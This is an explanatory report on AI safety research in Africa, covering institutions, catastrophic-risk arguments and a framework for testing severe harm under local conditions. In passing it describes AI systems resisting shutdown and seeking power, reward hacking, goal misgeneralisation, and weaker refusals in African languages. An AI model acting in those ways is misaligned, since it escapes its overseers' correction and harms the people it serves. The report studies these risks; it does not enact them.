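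The Stellenbosch researchers focused more on government and local use, according to the Policy Innovation Lab. Gray Manicom is investigating whether mechanistic interpretability can help adapt AI models to African settings. If researchers knew which internal parts of a model handle a certain task, they might be able to change only those parts.

Willem Fourie, who chairs the lab, and Isabel Ray presented a framework for making a model's values explicit. Developers often train a model with a second model that scores its answers, but outsiders can't tell from a single score whether an answer did well for being honest, kind or obedient. Fourie and Ray want to split the score into separate moral components that an auditor could inspect. The framework is still theoretical, but it is an example of alignment work by local researchers outside the core safety community.

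### The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security

The African Hub has stronger institutional backing. UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance launched it on 28 September 2025 as one of 13 research laboratories in the AI4D programme. Jonathan Shock, director of the UCT AI Initiative, and Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive, lead the hub. It plans three years of research, training and policy advice.

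AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) defines safety as technical work to make AI systems run reliably without causing new harm, and security as defending them against deliberate attack. Most of the hub's research is about social harm, although these definitions sound close to those of a frontier safety laboratory.

In the project on AI-related harm to women and girls, researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to classify harms and build a register of them. A register could help officials see which abuses are common and which existing laws don't cover. The work was still in progress when the Global Center reported on it in 2026.

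The UCT AI Initiative's *Research & Innovation Focus* lists more technical plans, including small tools to detect disinformation in African languages and red-teaming methods for African-trained AI systems. It also includes the African Compute Initiative, which aims to give researchers more of the specialised chips they need for safety work. The compute project held its first workshop in June 2026.

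Besides the technical safety course, the teaching plans include an interdisciplinary Honours course and an AI diplomacy curriculum for policymakers. The UCT AI Initiative's *Policy & Governance Work* lists quick research for African governments and support for African delegations at international meetings.

The hub itself described most of this as planned, so its results are hard to judge. In August 2026 the UCT AI Initiative advertised a master's fellowship in AI governance and "harm mapping", which may be one of the promised research places. The white paper by Segun and colleagues came out a month before the launch, so it should not count as a result of the hub. One year is a short time for a university project that has to recruit students and get courses approved.

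Julius reports that the main speaker at the hub's launch, Technecultura founder Chinasa Okolo, wanted tests in many languages and more public participation in AI governance. Shock argued in another launch speech that Africa's diversity could benefit everyone, because a tool that works there may be more robust elsewhere. That is plausible for a system that must handle many languages and poor data, but nobody at the hub has yet tested the idea on a frontier model.

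### How a human rights organisation came to work on AI safety

The Global Center on AI Governance launched the hub in only its second year of operation. The center aims to reduce the inequalities that AI can deepen, and its methods come mainly from social science and law. For a study of South African attitudes to AI, for example, it added questions to a national survey of 3,095 people. About two-thirds had a very limited idea of what "AI" refers to, according to the center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026).

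Education is another large part of the center's work. It runs short courses with UCT, the University of Pretoria and the University of the Witwatersrand on subjects such as human rights and the economics of AI. It planned a free online course in responsible AI for 200 people but accepted more than 1,000 because demand was high.

The center moved into safety after what it describes as a shift in the international debate from innovation to safety. Samuel Segun, a senior researcher there, led the joint white paper. The partnership with UCT followed, and in February 2026 the center helped found a network of organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America that work on trustworthy AI.

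The center had already worked on bias, gender and the effects of AI on rights, and the white paper grouped these under safety, alongside cybercrime and threats to critical sectors. This was partly a change of label, since the hub's work on harm to women would fit easily into a responsible AI programme. But the planned technical course and red-teaming workshops would bring the center closer to frontier safety if they go ahead.

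In the annual report, Adams defends the broad approach on principle, arguing that people who understand inequality and weak public services should help to shape AI, along with those who have the technology. On this view, a definition of safety that covers only catastrophe leaves most Africans out of the discussion. But a small team that defines safety so broadly may never get to the rare but enormous harms, which few others on the continent study.

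### Where the two strands meet

Students in effective altruism first asked whether advanced AI could endanger humanity, then learned the technical skills to study it. The Global Center started with the question of who gains and who loses from AI, and later made safety part of it.

As a result, AI Safety South Africa can organise a fellowship quickly, and two papers from its fellowship appeared within four months of the closing event. However, it depends heavily on a few people and cannot offer degrees. The hub moves more slowly but can supervise students, teach accredited courses and speak to governments with a university's backing.

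Shock is the most important link. Besides leading the hub, Shock was one of the UCT staff attached to the fellowship, and the UCT AI Initiative was a partner in it. Formanek, a doctoral student at UCT, is another link.

The two sides also sound alike when they address South Africans. TimesLIVE's *Innovate Africa* introduces Hyams's team by raising the problems of biased systems and unchecked automation, and describes its mission as giving African businesses, regulators and communities a say before others decide for them. The hub could describe itself in almost the same words. However, Hyams puts catastrophic risk first on Manifund, where most readers are donors interested in AI risk.

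The groups have less contact in their research. AI Safety South Africa held an evening to discuss the Global Center's white paper because people in its community kept asking how AI affects the Global South. Two people attended, according to AI Safety South Africa's *Reading Group & Discussion*. The fellowship's organisers had hoped its results would help set the hub's research direction, but there is no clear sign of this so far. Habermolt would be the easiest place to start. The hub wants marginalised communities to influence AI policy, and an agent that replaces its user's opinion with a generic one would be a serious problem for those communities.

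## Why do these researchers say Africa should care about catastrophic AI risk?

Researchers at the ILINA Program argue that Africans would suffer more than people in richer regions if advanced AI went badly wrong, and that African governments have more influence over its development than outsiders assume. Anthonio Oladimeji, the Nigerian organiser, adds that catastrophe could come through a gradual loss of human oversight in countries with weak public institutions. Critics answer that countries without reliable electricity have more urgent problems, and that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes.

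The researchers show that advanced AI could do great damage in Africa. They have more trouble showing that a poor government should spend time and money on the most extreme risks, because much of their evidence is about harms that are serious but not catastrophic.

### Exposure: why the damage could be worse in Africa

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that match people at economically valuable work and can pursue long-term goals with little supervision, and they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that these systems would worsen problems that many countries of the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) already have, and describe six ways this could happen.

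One reason is that AI could take away jobs. Many poor countries have tried to develop by selling cheap labour, and companies in rich countries have moved telemarketing and computer support there. If AI can do this work, the companies may bring it home and automate it, and robots could later do the same to factory jobs. Most of the profits would go to the few countries that build the models. This is plausible for Kenya, which does online work for foreign companies, but less so for Zambia, which mostly exports copper. Abungu and colleagues do not estimate the losses, so it is unclear whether they would come near 5% of GDP, the level at which Ireri and colleagues call a risk severe.

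War is a more direct threat to life. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020, and more than 50 between other armed groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons make it easier for leaders to wage war because fewer of their own soldiers die. They also let small groups launch large attacks, and a mistake by one automated system could set off rapid strikes and counterstrikes.

Some experts doubt that African armed groups would have the knowledge or computing power to use such weapons. Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign governments would supply these groups, noting that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates already face accusations of sending drones and weapons to the warring sides in Sudan. That is good evidence that weapons spread, but those drones do not need frontier AI. The biological danger does depend on highly capable systems, because a future model might guide someone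 with no training through designing and testing a new pathogen. An outbreak would threaten every continent, and the paper gives no separate evidence that Africa would suffer more.

The argument about repression is better grounded in African history. A government could set AI agents to watch its critics indefinitely, send them threats and produce fake videos to discredit them. It might also prefer armed machines to soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on protesters. About 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule by 1980. Many still have weak privacy laws and courts that give in to political pressure, and AI is already reportedly used to monitor journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. The motive, the tools and the weak checks on power all exist today. But Abungu and colleagues go too far when they call it "infinitely likely" that leaders will feel emboldened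 to copy repressive predecessors, since they also describe a wave of democratisation since the 1970s.

Their evidence on manipulation is thinner. They expect future systems to know a great deal about each user and to talk like a trusted friend. They argue that poorer countries are more vulnerable, citing surveys in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. They also cite an adult literacy rate of 66% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020, against 89% worldwide. But South Africa is the only African country among the four, and people who say they trust AI are not necessarily easy to fool. The Global Center's survey suggests that many South Africans are unsure what "AI" refers to, so their answers about trust may not be very informative.

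Abungu and colleagues also fear that AI will deepen the dominance of Western culture. Models learn mostly from Western text, and the people who guide their later training bring their own values to it. The paper argues that retraining the models on local data would leave their basic values in place. Oladimeji agrees, and calls such models "architecturally compromised from the start". But the paper also cites a study that found GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the difference to late training with human feedback. If late training can change a model's values that much, local trainers could presumably change them too.

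The last danger is mass death from misalignment. Some AI systems have already won games by exploiting a glitch instead of playing well. A far more capable system with a faulty goal might avoid shutdown, gather resources and seek power, which Abungu and colleagues think could end in human extinction. This is the clearest example of a catastrophic risk, but it would threaten everyone. For the Global South, they make the moral argument that it would be especially unjust for people there to die because of a technology that others built and profited from.

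Most of the dangers most closely linked to Africa, such as repression and job losses, could not kill thousands of people at once. War is the main exception.

Abungu and colleagues conclude that governments should try to influence advanced AI while companies are still developing it. They think domestic rules would have limited effect, because people can get around a national block with software that hides their location, and the data centres that run the models may be abroad. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI. But a government too weak to regulate AI at home may also struggle to influence it abroad, so their advice makes sense only if poorer countries have some real means of influence.

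### Agency: what can countries without AI companies do?

Abungu had tried to identify those means in 2023 with Malonza and Adan, who were also ILINA researchers. Their paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, disputes the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter in preventing an AI catastrophe. It makes four claims, about where companies train models, who supplies human feedback, who modifies open models and who writes international rules. Most of its cases come from India and Singapore, and Abungu's 2024 paper doesn't count Singapore as part of the Global South.

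#### Data centres

Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, which a company could rent in a poorer country. The data centre can be far from users because training doesn't require constant communication with them. The host government could therefore inspect data centres, punish companies that fail to report large training runs, and cooperate with foreign regulators.

In Africa, this applies mainly to South Africa, where Amazon and Microsoft have data centres. Abungu and colleagues use 10 megawatts as the minimum size for training the most capable models, and suggest that Amazon's site is large enough because a 10-megawatt solar farm serves it. But the solar farm's size is weak evidence of how much power the data centre uses, and companies now train their largest models at much bigger sites. Abungu and colleagues also accept that American regulation is probably the main way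 to control American companies.

#### Human feedback

Developers often improve a model by asking people to compare its answers, then training it to give the kind they prefer. Workers in poorer countries do some of this labelling. Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Kenya and Uganda, labelled data for OpenAI and reportedly paid Kenyans about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that such countries could raise minimum wages and taxes in the industry. Both would make advanced AI more expensive to build, and higher wages would also help the workers.

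The claim does apply to Kenya and Uganda, but the policy could backfire. OpenAI hired Sama to help limit biased and harmful outputs, and the paper describes human feedback as arguably the best known way to align a model. Taxing that feedback would therefore partly tax safety work. Companies could also pay the extra cost, as Abungu and colleagues admit, or they could move the work to another country or let AI systems provide more of the feedback.

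#### Open models

Some companies publish their models for anyone to download and modify. Modifying one now takes much less hardware, because a developer can leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of added numbers. A refinement of this method cut the memory needed to modify a large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on one specialised chip. Abungu and colleagues worry that someone could turn a powerful open model into an equally powerful but misaligned one. They suggest that governments could require developers to assess and report the risks.

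They see this mainly as a matter for India and Singapore, because African countries ranked near the bottom of a 2023 index of national AI capacity, with South Africa 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last at 62nd. But a low national ranking would not stop a skilled group with a single chip.

Poor infrastructure is a bigger obstacle to building models than to modifying them. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* reports that countries in sub-Saharan Africa have an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. A small team could avoid that problem by renting a chip abroad. The claim may therefore apply to more African countries than Abungu and colleagues suggest. However, many of the imitation models they describe copied a stronger system's style better than its abilities.

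#### International rules

All African states can take part in diplomacy, and the paper's best African example is about medicines. In 2001, when HIV/AIDS was devastating South Africa, the African Group at the World Trade Organization (WTO) joined Brazil, India and others in demanding a meeting on drug patents. Later that year, WTO members confirmed that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003, they allowed countries without enough drug factories to import these copies.

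The comparison with AI is imperfect. The African Group wanted more freedom under a rule that already bound its members, whereas African governments would be asking the United States and China to restrain their own AI companies, and they have less to bargain with. The paper's climate example has the same weakness, since India successfully argued in 2015 that rich countries should accept heavier duties than poor ones.

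Abungu and colleagues see that this influence could work against safety. If African governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to their development, they may support weaker international rules and relax their own privacy and labour laws. The researchers therefore want officials to learn about the dangers early. They also want rich countries to include poorer ones in negotiations from the start, because governments that have to fight for a place may distrust whatever the others agree on.

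### Weak oversight as a route to catastrophe

Oladimeji argues that advanced AI is reaching African countries before many of them have institutions that can supervise it. Some governments are already adopting AI surveillance tools, and disinformation spreads where many people have little practice in checking what they read. On this view, catastrophe could come without a rogue superintelligence, as people gradually lose the ability to question or correct what AI systems do. The Cape Town fellowship offered a similar idea, "gradual disempowerment", as a research topic.

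In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) explains how a safeguard can work in one country and fail in another. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, gives the example of a company's public report on its AI system. Such a report is useful where courts, regulators and journalists can act on it, but without them the company can disclose a danger and nothing happens.

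Ordinary people also need to understand a danger before they can complain about it. In *Epistemic Exclusion of the Hausa Language in AI Safety*, a translator of safety material describes making a flyer for school pupils in Gombe, in northern Nigeria. Hausa had no ready words for some of the ideas, and the closest phrases often failed to convey them.

These accounts support the claim that oversight is weak, but they don't show how weak oversight could lead to catastrophe. If a health ministry let a foreign AI system manage the national supply of medicines and had no staff who could spot its errors, thousands of people could die. Oladimeji's examples, surveillance and disinformation, usually do their damage more slowly.

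It is even harder to see how weak oversight in Nigeria could cause a worldwide disaster. Nigerian regulators do not supervise the companies that train frontier models, so better regulators there would not make those models safer. Oladimeji concedes that even middle powers such as Canada probably cannot stop the race to build advanced AI, but argues that they can determine whether the "landing" is controlled or catastrophic. Oladimeji also says Nigeria has much less capacity to do this than Canada.

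### Is safety a luxury?

In November 2025 Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian investor, told an audience in London that "Africa should not even talk about AI" when ordinary electricity is not available on the continent. The Tony Elumelu Foundation has the transcript in *Our Founder, Tony O. Elumelu CFR's Full Remarks on CNN's Global Perspective*. *The Inequality Gap Threatens to Dim Africa's Bright AI Future*, from his company Heirs Holdings, says that some 600 million Africans have no electricity. Nigeria generates about 5,000 megawatts for more than 200 million people.

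Elumelu was calling for investment in infrastructure and did not mention AI safety. According to Nairametrics' *Elumelu calls AI Africa's next leap at IMF World Bank meetings* (2025), he had praised AI's potential in Washington a few weeks earlier. He probably meant that electricity has to come first.

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) quote the remark and set out a broader objection. A government short of clinics, schools and power stations may reasonably treat AI safety as a luxury that can wait until it has met basic needs. This would help explain why the official speeches and strategies they studied focus much more on AI's opportunities than its dangers. They see some merit in the explanation but offer two replies.

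The first reason is that Africa already faces the risks that matter most to it. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are happening now, and countries are becoming dependent on foreign technology and on rules that others wrote. Governments therefore cannot treat dealing with these harms as a luxury to be put off.

This is a good reason to regulate the AI that Africans already use, but it does not show that a poor country should give scarce attention to catastrophic risk. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation and biased software, from "structural" ones, such as extreme concentration of power and misaligned systems. Their present-day examples are nearly all proximate. They add that disinformation can weaken democracy and so make it easier for a few people to seize power. That is possible, but they do not test the claim.

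Their argument about dependence is stronger. A country that chooses its suppliers and standards before it has thought about safety may find them hard to change later, so waiting is risky even if the worst dangers are years away. But the country would mainly lose control over its own policy, which is far less serious than mass death.

The second reply is that politics partly creates the trade-off between safety and growth. Technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent, and officials hear far more about AI's benefits than its limits. This may explain why governments neglect safety, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to. If a ministry has only three people who understand AI, time they spend on frontier risk still takes them away from other work, regardless of who set the agenda.

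The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) reports another argument from a webinar, that African countries with poor safety standards could lose access to foreign markets, so safety might pay for itself. This argument could persuade a trade minister, but the standards that matter to customers abroad are more likely to cover privacy and reliability than extinction.

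The biological danger that Abungu and colleagues describe gives Africa a good reason to care. Someone who has never had electricity could still die in a pandemic that began with an AI system's advice. Poverty limits how much people gain from advanced AI, but it doesn't protect them from its worst failures. Rich countries might handle the problem for everyone, but they have little reason to plan for what happens in a Malawian clinic.

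Even then, an African government would need to know that its efforts could reduce the danger. Sending a few officials to international negotiations costs little and might help, but a large domestic programme on misaligned AI would be much harder to justify. Abungu, Malonza and Adan write in their 2023 paper that they do not regard AI catastrophe as obviously the most important problem anyone could work on, only as one of several.

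### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics accept that AI could be catastrophic but think the idea gets too much attention. Batungwanayo and Martin, from the University of KwaZulu-Natal and the University of Cape Town, were drawn to the effective altruism movement by its work on global health and poverty, problems they say Africans face every day. When they joined its discussions, they noticed its emphasis on existential risk from AI. They want a balance between the two causes.

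Orembo focuses on which harms researchers measure. International testing concentrates on what a model can do, such as deceive people or help make weapons, but many harms in Africa come from how institutions use AI systems. A lender's software may reject informal workers who have no financial records, or a welfare office may automate its decisions and offer no appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms. Orembo calls them "existential" for the people affected, which stretches the word, but also says that frontier risks deserve serious attention.

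*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) measures how research priorities have changed, though not in Africa specifically. It used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities.

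Part of this contrast comes from the way Silva and Oduro defined their categories. They gave each paper only one main focus and defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups, so a paper about racial discrimination would normally count as ethics. Safety research has grown, but that does not prove that it took money or people from ethics research.

Frontier safety work within Africa is too small to have crowded out much. About a dozen people have it as their main subject, and the responsible AI field is far larger. Orembo's complaint is more convincing when applied to international bodies, because they decide which dangers to test for and which languages the tests cover.

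These researchers have usually answered the charge that AI safety ignores present harms by broadening the meaning of safety. The Global Center on AI Governance concluded from its webinar that safety in Africa goes beyond fears of superintelligence, and Segun and colleagues take the same approach. The broader meaning answers the charge, but it does not strengthen the case for caring about catastrophic risk.

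Broadening the term "safety" also worries people who care most about present harms. At a seminar in June 2025, Jantina De Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge when people treat it as part of safety, according to the University of Cape Town. People might then look for a technical fix to a political problem, or think that justice only requires avoiding harm. For example, an office might use a register of faulty welfare decisions to correct its software without anyone asking why poor people had no right of appeal.

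One case from the webinar does bear directly on catastrophic risk. Work by Mino Health AI Labs, a Ghanaian developer of medical AI, suggested that a system trained on biological data could also be used to design new, highly toxic agents. The speakers concluded that even well-intentioned developers should look for dangerous uses before they release a system. Designing a poison on a computer is much easier than making and spreading it. The Global Center's summary also gives no details of any test. Still, this debate has few examples from African laboratories of a danger that could kill large numbers of people.

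## How would AI systems be tested for severe harm in African conditions?

The most detailed African proposal is the February 2026 paper by Ireri and colleagues. Evaluators would start from a disaster that could kill thousands of people or cost a country 5% of its GDP. They would work out how frontier AI could cause it in a place short of electricity, staff and internet connections, then test the system under those conditions. Ireri and colleagues ran no tests. Other teams have since published large sets of safety tests in African languages, but these mostly check how chatbots answer harmful requests.

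### Why passing a test elsewhere may not be enough

Ireri and colleagues warn that an AI system's test results may not carry over to places where conditions differ from those the test assumed. They call this the portability problem. They had already disputed the view that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, put forward in Geneva in July 2026. According to Orembo, he argued that when countries agree on how to test AI systems and measure their risks, safety travels with the technology.

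Their evidence is mostly about hospitals and power supplies. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization (WHO) considers necessary for universal health care. Suppose an AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose once in every thousand answers. A pharmacist at a large hospital would probably notice, but a rural clinic with one nurse and no working computer records might not, so the same error rate would do more harm there.

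Failures can also spread. For example, a power cut may stop water pumps and phone networks as well as clinics. Ireri and colleagues argue that many African systems are essential, support other essential systems, and already work under strain. Under these conditions, an AI system could do serious harm without malfunctioning in a narrow technical sense.

The question is practical because there are already plans to bring frontier models into African clinics. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only about 1% of the world's health data comes from Africa.

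Ireri and colleagues argue that African doctors who learn from foreign textbooks adjust to local patients through practice, while an AI system may not adjust unless its developers train and test it for that. This argument is weaker for current models, which can read a clinic's own guidelines before answering if the clinic has them in digital form.

All this makes the portability problem likely, but Ireri and colleagues do not describe a frontier system that passed its tests and then caused severe harm in an African country.

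### How much harm counts as severe

To set a casualty threshold for severe harm, Ireri and colleagues looked at recent atrocities and political crises. Attacks in Axum, Ethiopia, killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in 2020. Boko Haram killed between 150 and 2,000 people in the Nigerian town of Baga within five days. Côte d'Ivoire's crisis after the 2010 election killed at least 3,000 over five months. They conclude that speed matters as well as scale, so they count harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people over months or hundreds within weeks.

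The shorter definition they recommend to evaluators mentions only thousands, so anyone who used it alone would miss a massacre like the one in Axum.

Ireri and colleagues tie their financial threshold for severe harm to the size of a country's economy, comparing the effects of a $200 billion disaster on Kenya and Britain. The loss would be roughly 150% of Kenya's annual GDP of about $130 billion, and 20 times its foreign reserves. It would be 6% of Britain's GDP of about $3.6 trillion, and Britain could cover most of it from its $175 billion in reserves and borrow the rest.

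| Threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage | Share of Kenya's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 150% at $200 billion |
| California | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 0.8% |
| New York (the bill that Ireri and colleagues cite) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | 0.8% |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of the country's GDP | 5%, or $6.5 billion |

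The table has no comparable figure for Google DeepMind because its safety framework is based on what a model can do and does not specify a number of deaths or dollars.

The 5% rule produces very different thresholds across countries. In São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy, the threshold is about $41 million. California's $1 billion threshold is more than the country produces in a year. In Britain, 5% is $180 billion, close to the companies' figure. Kenya's threshold under the rule is much lower than the companies' but higher than California's.

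Ireri and colleagues recommend that AI developers adopt this kind of relative threshold. If a company replaced its present figure with 5% of GDP, it would have a weaker standard in the richest countries, because 5% of a $20 trillion economy is $1 trillion. It would do better to use whichever figure is lower. The rule also counts losses country by country, so a failure that cost ten neighbouring countries 4% of GDP each would not be severe in any of them.

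### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The next step is to explain how the harm would happen. Ireri and colleagues divide the explanation into three parts:

- The **hazard** is the source of danger, such as a person who uses a model maliciously.
- The **vulnerability** is the weakness that lets the danger do damage.
- The **exposure** is the extent to which people and systems come into contact with the danger.

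Their example is malaria. In 1955 the WHO began a worldwide campaign to eliminate the disease, largely by spraying, with much the same plan everywhere. It worked in many regions and failed in others, including Africa, where malaria was still the fourth most common cause of death in 2021. The hazard was the same everywhere, but in Africa it affected large areas, and health services were too weak to treat existing patients while money went to eradication. In some places, reducing cases might have been wiser than trying to end the disease.

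The example shows how a plan that works in one place can fail in another, although malaria also spreads more easily in some climates than in others. It separates the three parts less clearly, because Ireri and colleagues describe exposure partly as a lack of health infrastructure, which they also count as vulnerability.

They don't take an AI risk through every step, but the clinic programme could serve as an example. The hazard could be a model that mistakes the early signs of an epidemic for a common illness. The vulnerability would be a shortage of staff and laboratories to correct the mistake, and the exposure would be the number of clinics that use the same model. Evaluators could test the model with incomplete records, messages that mix two languages and a connection that drops, then count how often it misses the outbreak. They would still have to show that the mistake could lead to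 thousands of deaths.

### Which harms the framework leaves out

Two more conditions limit the list of severe risks. One is the "but-for" test, which lawyers use to decide whether something caused an injury. A risk qualifies only if the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. Ireri and colleagues chose this demanding test to direct scarce money to cases where AI is the core of the problem.

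The test leaves out harms to which AI only contributes, including some large ones. If ethnic violence would have killed 200 people, but AI-written incitement spread it and 3,000 died, the case qualifies. If the violence would have killed 2,500 people anyway and AI doubled the number, the case does not qualify, although AI caused almost as many extra deaths as in the first case. An evaluator would also have to estimate how many people would have died without AI, which is hard even after a war has ended.

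Many disinformation cases would not count as frontier AI risks, even if they ended in mass violence, because older or smaller models can already write convincing propaganda.

The other condition is that the harm must be sudden. Ireri and colleagues assume that a society can manage harm more easily when spread over many years. They would class 1,000 deaths over a decade as a social effect of AI and study them with other methods.

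This rules out most job losses. The University of Cape Town account of the June 2025 seminar treats job displacement as a safety risk, and Segun and colleagues include both labour and environmental harm. Abungu, who co-wrote both papers, also listed job losses among the main dangers of advanced AI in 2024. Job losses could be sudden if several foreign companies automated their call centres in the same year, but in Kenya they would also have to cost $6.5 billion to count. The "gradual disempowerment" that the Cape Town fellowship studied is almost by definition not sudden, so it would not count either.

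Ireri and colleagues suggest working backwards from past disasters and asking where frontier AI could have made them worse. This keeps the work close to evidence, but they also admit that it cannot identify a wholly new kind of danger, and they invite others to develop a method that can. Some of the dangers that most worry frontier safety researchers, such as an AI system that resists shutdown, have no past disaster to start from.

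### Choosing a method for each setting

Ireri and colleagues compare several ways of building a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen, and match them to conditions common in Africa.

| Condition | Suggested method | What researchers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting, with simple scenario planning | Look up how similar past events turned out, then adjust for what is new about AI |
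| Poor internet access | Scenario planning | Imagine several futures, including harm that reaches people who are offline |
| Few technical experts | Structured expert elicitation | Ask experts for probabilities and give more weight to those who do well on test questions |
| Weak government | System-theoretic process analysis | Trace who should notice and correct a failure, and find where that control breaks down |
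| Armed conflict | Hybrid threat modelling | Combine several methods and include local grievances and armed groups |

People without internet access can still be at risk from AI. AI-written rumours can reach them by radio or text message, and a foreign organisation may use AI to make decisions about them without their knowledge. Ireri and colleagues therefore want scenario planners to look for indirect routes to harm.

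One proposal for places where experts are scarce is to split the work. Western AI specialists would estimate how models' abilities will improve, and African health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would estimate what those abilities could do locally. This is sensible in a country with no AI researchers, but it understates the expertise available on the continent, since AI Safety South Africa already studies how dangerous abilities develop.

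The analysis of weak governments has the most direct consequences for design. Many safety plans assume that a person will step in when an AI system goes wrong. Where power cuts and slow connections are common, that person may notice the problem too late or be unable to stop it. Ireri and colleagues recommend systems that fail safely without human intervention, citing a 2020 study of cybersecurity in Rwandan health care.

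A country at war usually also has little money, poor internet access, few experts and a weak government, and the matching includes no rule for choosing among the five answers. System-theoretic process analysis takes a lot of work, which makes it a difficult recommendation for the places that most need it. The only source cited for hybrid threat modelling is a web article about software security.

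Reference class forecasting, by contrast, is cheap but needs good records of past events. *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) addresses the need for such records. Until good records of AI incidents exist, forecasters will have to rely on records of wars, epidemics and blackouts in which AI played no part.

### Is there an African form of misalignment?

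So far AI has made existing dangers worse. Ireri and colleagues also ask whether a system could develop aims of its own in some way that is peculiar to Africa, and they conclude that it could not. Developers train a model by adjusting it again and again to score better on some measure, and the argument takes the parts of that process in turn:

1. **The method of adjustment.** The mathematics is the same everywhere. A model that finds a loophole in its scoring will exploit it in Lagos as readily as in London. Researchers call this reward hacking.
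2. **The design of the model.** African developers use the same basic designs as everyone else. These designs make some patterns easier to learn than others, so a model may learn a goal that matched the intended one during training and differs from it later. That fault, goal misgeneralisation, can also happen anywhere.
3. **The data.** African languages, values and living conditions do differ from those in most training data. Ireri and colleagues reply that every dataset is a sample from one broad range of human behaviour, and African data falls within that range. The difference is a distributional shift, meaning that the system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. The shift reveals a fault that was already there.

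Further training on local data doesn't change the conclusion, in their view, because it only alters which of the model's possible behaviours appear.

The claims about method and design are hard to dispute. The claim about data is more of an assumption, and its reference is a 1995 book on statistical learning, which cannot settle whether human values vary within a single range. The conclusion also depends on what "distinct" means. The same type of fault could appear once a year in one country and every day in another, and an evaluator would care about that difference even if the mechanism were the same.

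Still, the argument gives companies a selfish reason to pay attention, because a fault that Hausa speakers discover may also affect English speakers. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and Hamidouche, 2026) provides some evidence for the general idea. It found that models refused harmful requests less often in seven African languages than in English. But this is a failure of safeguards against misuse and does not show that a model has the wrong aims. Some answers were also confused because the models had not understood the question.

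### What the tests would cost

Evaluators can get the software free. Inspect, a toolkit from Britain's AI Security Institute, lets researchers build and repeat tests. ControlArena, which the institute made with the non-profit Redwood Research, tests whether safeguards hold against an uncooperative AI agent. Neither supplies African-language data or realistic local conditions.

Ireri and colleagues put the price of using the best commercial models at $10 or more per million output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. They say a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month, before counting input, additional models and failed attempts. But at $10 per million, 50 million tokens cost $500. Their note on the figure links to a website that compares models but doesn't explain the calculation. They may have given a yearly cost as a monthly one, since $500 a month is $6,000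 a year.

The correction makes paying monthly fees look cheaper than buying a computer. Ireri and colleagues say that a computer able to run a mid-sized open model costs $4,500 to $9,000. At $6,000 a month in fees, even the most expensive would pay for itself in six weeks. At $500 a month it would take a year and a half, by which time the model would be out of date. The hardware for the largest open models starts at about $40,000 second-hand, which equals 80 months of fees at $500 a month.

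A serious project would still be expensive. Testing five models in ten languages, with 50 million tokens for each model in each language, would cost $25,000. Ireri and colleagues suggest using small models for routine work and expensive ones only for difficult cases, compressing open models to run on cheaper machines, and sharing hardware between institutions.

#### Do falling prices help?

AI prices have fallen fast since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops 13-fold each year. At that rate, a $500 job would cost about $38 one year later on the cheapest model of equal ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the fall at about 47% a quarter across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

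This fall in cost doesn't help someone who has to test the newest model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of a fixed level of ability fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose three- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. If safety tests followed the same trend, the $500 job would cost $1,500 to $9,000 on the next year's best model.

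A small African team could instead test open models, which outsiders can also examine and modify, as Brookings notes. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between open models and the best models widened again in 2025.

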